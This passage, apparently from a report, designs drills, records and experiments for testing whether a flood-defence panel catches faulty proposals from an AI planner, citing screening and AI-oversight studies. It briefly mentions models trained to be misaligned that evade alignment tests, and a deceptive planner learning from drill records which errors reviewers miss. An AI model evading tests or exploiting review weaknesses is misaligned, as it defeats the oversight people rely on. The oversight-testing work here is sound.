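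Comparing individual screeners also took many images. At first, each person had to view 93 images before about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Four years later the number was 189, probably because so many screeners were scoring near the maximum. Experts prefer a 90% level when a score affects someone's job, and the number needed for that rose from 357 to 728. The airport's data also lacked a proper count of false alarms, so a screener's good score could partly reflect a tendency to flag more images as threats.

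Some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and found that threats lying at an odd angle to the other objects were easier to spot. About one image in six had this fault. Without it, screeners would have missed only slightly more of the planted threats (12.8% instead of 11.7%). A drill for the flood panel could have more obvious giveaways, such as unjustified proposals that always arrive on a weekday.

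Planted cases may also improve detection, since people tend to miss things they rarely see. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students looked for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding extra trials that always contained a target raised detection of the real targets from 68% to 76%. In another, the students had two letters to find, and extra trials containing only one of them did not improve detection of the other. A panel that practises only on planted cases of slipped gauges may therefore get no better at noticing a missing evacuation option.

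The improvement may come partly from reviewers becoming more suspicious. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested planted cases as an alternative to having two people check every image. In their more realistic experiment, planting cases raised both correct detections and false alarms, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. Becker and colleagues found no rise in false alarms, but these were so rare in their experiments that a small rise would have been hard to see. Neither set of experiments used professionals, and spotting a shape is much simpler than judging a proposal to flood a district.

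### Drills for the flood panel

A city can test its review process by running drills outside the flood season and by planting small errors in the routine proposals, such as pump schedules, that the water board sees every week. A technician has to be ready to stop any planted proposal that the reviewers approve. The city cannot plant a false proposal during a real flood, because crews might act on it and the panel would lose time it needs to respond to the flood.

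*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, suggests a way to build the drills. An expert independently establishes the right answer to a case, saves that verified version, then changes one fact to make a matched pair. For the flood panel, both versions might contain the same map, the planner's 90% estimate, a six-hour deadline and the claim that the city will not survive. In the justified version, the painted depth marker agrees with the gauge. In the unjustified one, the marker reads half a metre lower, so the true risk is 2%. The panel learns the marker's reading only if someone phones to ask for it. The panel should see the two versions months apart, with different street names, so that members don't recognise the second.

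Some drills should use proposals that leave out important information instead of stating something false. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that planted 100 errors in ten research papers. The first errors were so basic that AI models caught them immediately, so the testers made better ones by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. In a flood drill, the proposal might omit a nursing home in the district or the planner's record of false alarms.

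A drill may also fail to measure what the city wants. AI developers have this problem with their own tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The city can check its drills by giving them to experienced dike engineers, who should do well, and to people who have only the planner's summary, who should not. If both groups score the same, the drills need more work. The city should not score answers to cases near the 32.5% threshold as right or wrong, because careful people can disagree about them.

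Some drills should run without the planner. Gan and Gan argue that a good automated checker gives an organisation less reason to maintain its people's skill. In a colonoscopy study they cite, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study could not separate lost skill from other changes, such as a different mix of patients. US nuclear regulators already require reactor operators to practise specified abnormal events every year.

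### What to record

A panel can vote correctly by guessing, without reviewing the proposal, so an observer from outside the city should record the following in each drill.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Approval, refusal or holding action, for justified and unjustified proposals separately | Both kinds of error, and any lean towards one of them |
| Each member's preferred option before and after reading the proposal | Whether members follow the planner when it is wrong |
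| Time spent on each step | Approval before anyone could have read the evidence |
| Alternatives considered | A choice between flooding and nothing |
| Checks requested, and from whom | Whether any evidence came from outside the planner |
| Reasons given | A right answer for a wrong reason, such as recognising a drill |

A holding action is the right response to an unjustified proposal if it leads to a check. When flooding the district is justified, a holding action that lasts until it is too late counts as a wrongful refusal.

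The second row should be calculated as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which measures how often people accept an AI's advice using only cases where it contradicts their first judgment, since someone who already agreed had nothing to accept. Suppose that in drills where flooding is right, members who first preferred another option switch to flooding in 60 of 80 cases. If they also switch in 50 of 80 cases where flooding is wrong, they are mostly following the planner regardless of the evidence.

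The length of a review also matters less than whether panel members used the time to get information that could have changed their votes. Ten minutes may be enough if the engineer has already found the fault, and a panel can spend five hours discussing the wrong question.

The city can keep similar records for real proposals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects they later find in AI-generated work, recording how severe each one was, how long it took to discover and what kind of human review the work had received. Such records miss errors that nobody discovers, so planted cases are still useful.

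### How many drills it takes

A panel that approves 20% of unjustified proposals has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing ten such drills without a mistake. The table shows this chance for two error rates.

| Unjustified proposals in drills | True error rate 20% | True error rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 5% |

The city needs 29 drills without a mistake to be 95% confident that the panel's error rate is below 10%, or 46 drills if it decides beforehand to allow one mistake. These figures assume that the drills are equally hard, that one result does not affect the next and that the panel's skill stays the same.

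The city would need another 29 drills with justified proposals to be equally confident about wrongful refusals. At one drill a month, all 58 would take almost five years, and by then the panel would have new members and the planner would have new software. Cities could share drills and pool their results, but that would measure the average panel rather than any particular one.

A few drills can still expose a serious problem. A panel that wrongly approves half of all unjustified proposals has only a 3% chance of rejecting five in a row. Five drills of each kind a year is therefore a reasonable start if the city uses them to find faults in its procedure, but they are far too few to rank individual members or justify removing one.

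### Fear and deception

A drill can reproduce a deadline, lack of sleep, contradictory phone calls and a map of the members' own streets, but it cannot make members fear for their families if they know it is a drill. Researchers have created such fear by lying. In experiments published in 1962, Mitchell Berkun and colleagues made US soldiers on a flight believe their aircraft was about to crash-land, then gave them forms to fill in. An ethics committee would be unlikely to allow such an experiment today.

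Deception can also put the public in danger. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill, and the recorded message included the words "this is not a drill". A worker who thought the attack was real sent an alert to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. A fake flood could start a real evacuation. It could also lead members to doubt the next real alarm, which would make a wrongful refusal more likely.

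Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted cases because they would not be able to deceive radiologists in a real clinic. The flood panel can follow the same principle. Members agree to unannounced drills when they join, and every drill begins with a clear statement that it is a drill. Anyone can leave, and the observer talks to members afterwards, since deciding who drowns may be distressing even in a drill. The district's representatives should be able to ask for a drill that uses an invented district instead of their own.

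Drills run under these rules don't show how real fear affects the panel, so a panel that passes a drill may still fail during a flood. The drill records also need protection, because a deceptive planner could learn from them which errors the panel tends to miss.

### The closest experiments so far

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. By contrast, an Israeli study ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a realistic replica of an AI system that the military uses to choose targets, according to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

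Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI. The difference was largest when many bystanders might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

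This is some evidence that people will not approve anything a machine proposes, but it does not show that participants judged well. More refusals prevent wrongful approvals only if the refused proposals were unjustified. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey, so participants' answers did not lead to real strikes. A reader of Schneier's post asks whether participants were more careful because researchers were watching, and quotes the study's mention of reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Neither Shereshevsky nor the abstract mentions survival framing or a comparison of more and less committed participants.

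*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) shows that researchers can compare advisers without deceiving anyone. Its 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was ChatGPT or a person. Neither kind of adviser changed what people did with the money. However, the choice was personal and nobody's group was at risk.

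### The missing experiment

An ethical experiment could put a group's place in a game at risk instead of its members' lives. Researchers would recruit volunteer groups, such as flood wardens, for a simulated flood season lasting several weeks. A group that lost its city would leave the game and forfeit £500 meant for its cause. A group could protect its city by flooding another group's district, but this would permanently take £250 from the other group's cause. All groups would agree to these rules beforehand.

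| What varies | Versions | How researchers set it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission commitment | Strong or weak | They measure it weeks earlier with the drawings of overlapping circles |
| Survival framing | "Your city will not survive" or the same risk in plain figures | They assign it at random |
| Proposer | An AI or a human engineer | They assign it at random |

Each participant judges both justified and unjustified proposals. To keep the labels truthful, researchers give an AI and an engineer the same data, including the same faulty gauge reading in the unjustified cases. They use only cases where both recommend flooding and put both recommendations into the same format. Kahn and colleagues used a similar mix of advice, but without a threat to anyone's group.

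Researchers cannot randomly assign commitment, such as twenty years of devotion to a city. If strongly committed people approve more unjustified proposals, the cause might be their age or experience rather than their commitment. Researchers can randomly assign the framing and the proposer, which allows firmer conclusions about their effects.

Suppose that survival framing raises wrongful approval from 30% to 40%. The number of people needed in each of the two groups compared is

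[1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 356.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (its power). The 0.35 is the average of the two rates. The calculation counts one unjustified case per person because several answers from the same person are not independent. Detecting a rise to only 35% would require almost 1,400 people in each group.

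Researchers could test whether survival framing matters on average with 712 people, 89 in each of the eight combinations. Testing whether it matters more when the proposer is an AI would take about 2,700 people if the framing raises wrongful approval by ten percentage points for an AI and not at all for a person. It would take about 10,700 if the increase occurs only when strongly committed people receive a survival claim from an AI.

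All these figures are for people deciding alone. To compare seven-member panels, researchers would need 356 panels in each group, or about 5,000 people for the simplest comparison. They should start with individuals and test panels only if the framing has a clear effect.

Approval rates for justified proposals would help to explain any rise in wrongful approvals. Suppose survival framing raises wrongful approvals from 30% to 40%. If approvals of justified proposals also rise, from 80% to 87%, *d′* hardly changes, so the framing has made people readier to approve but no worse at telling good proposals from bad. If approvals of justified proposals stay at 80%, *d′* falls from 1.37 to 1.09, so the framing has damaged people's judgment. In the first case, a city might require more votes for approval, after weighing the extra wrongful refusals. In the second, requiring more votes would not restore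 the panel's judgment, and the city should remove the survival wording before the panel reads the proposal.
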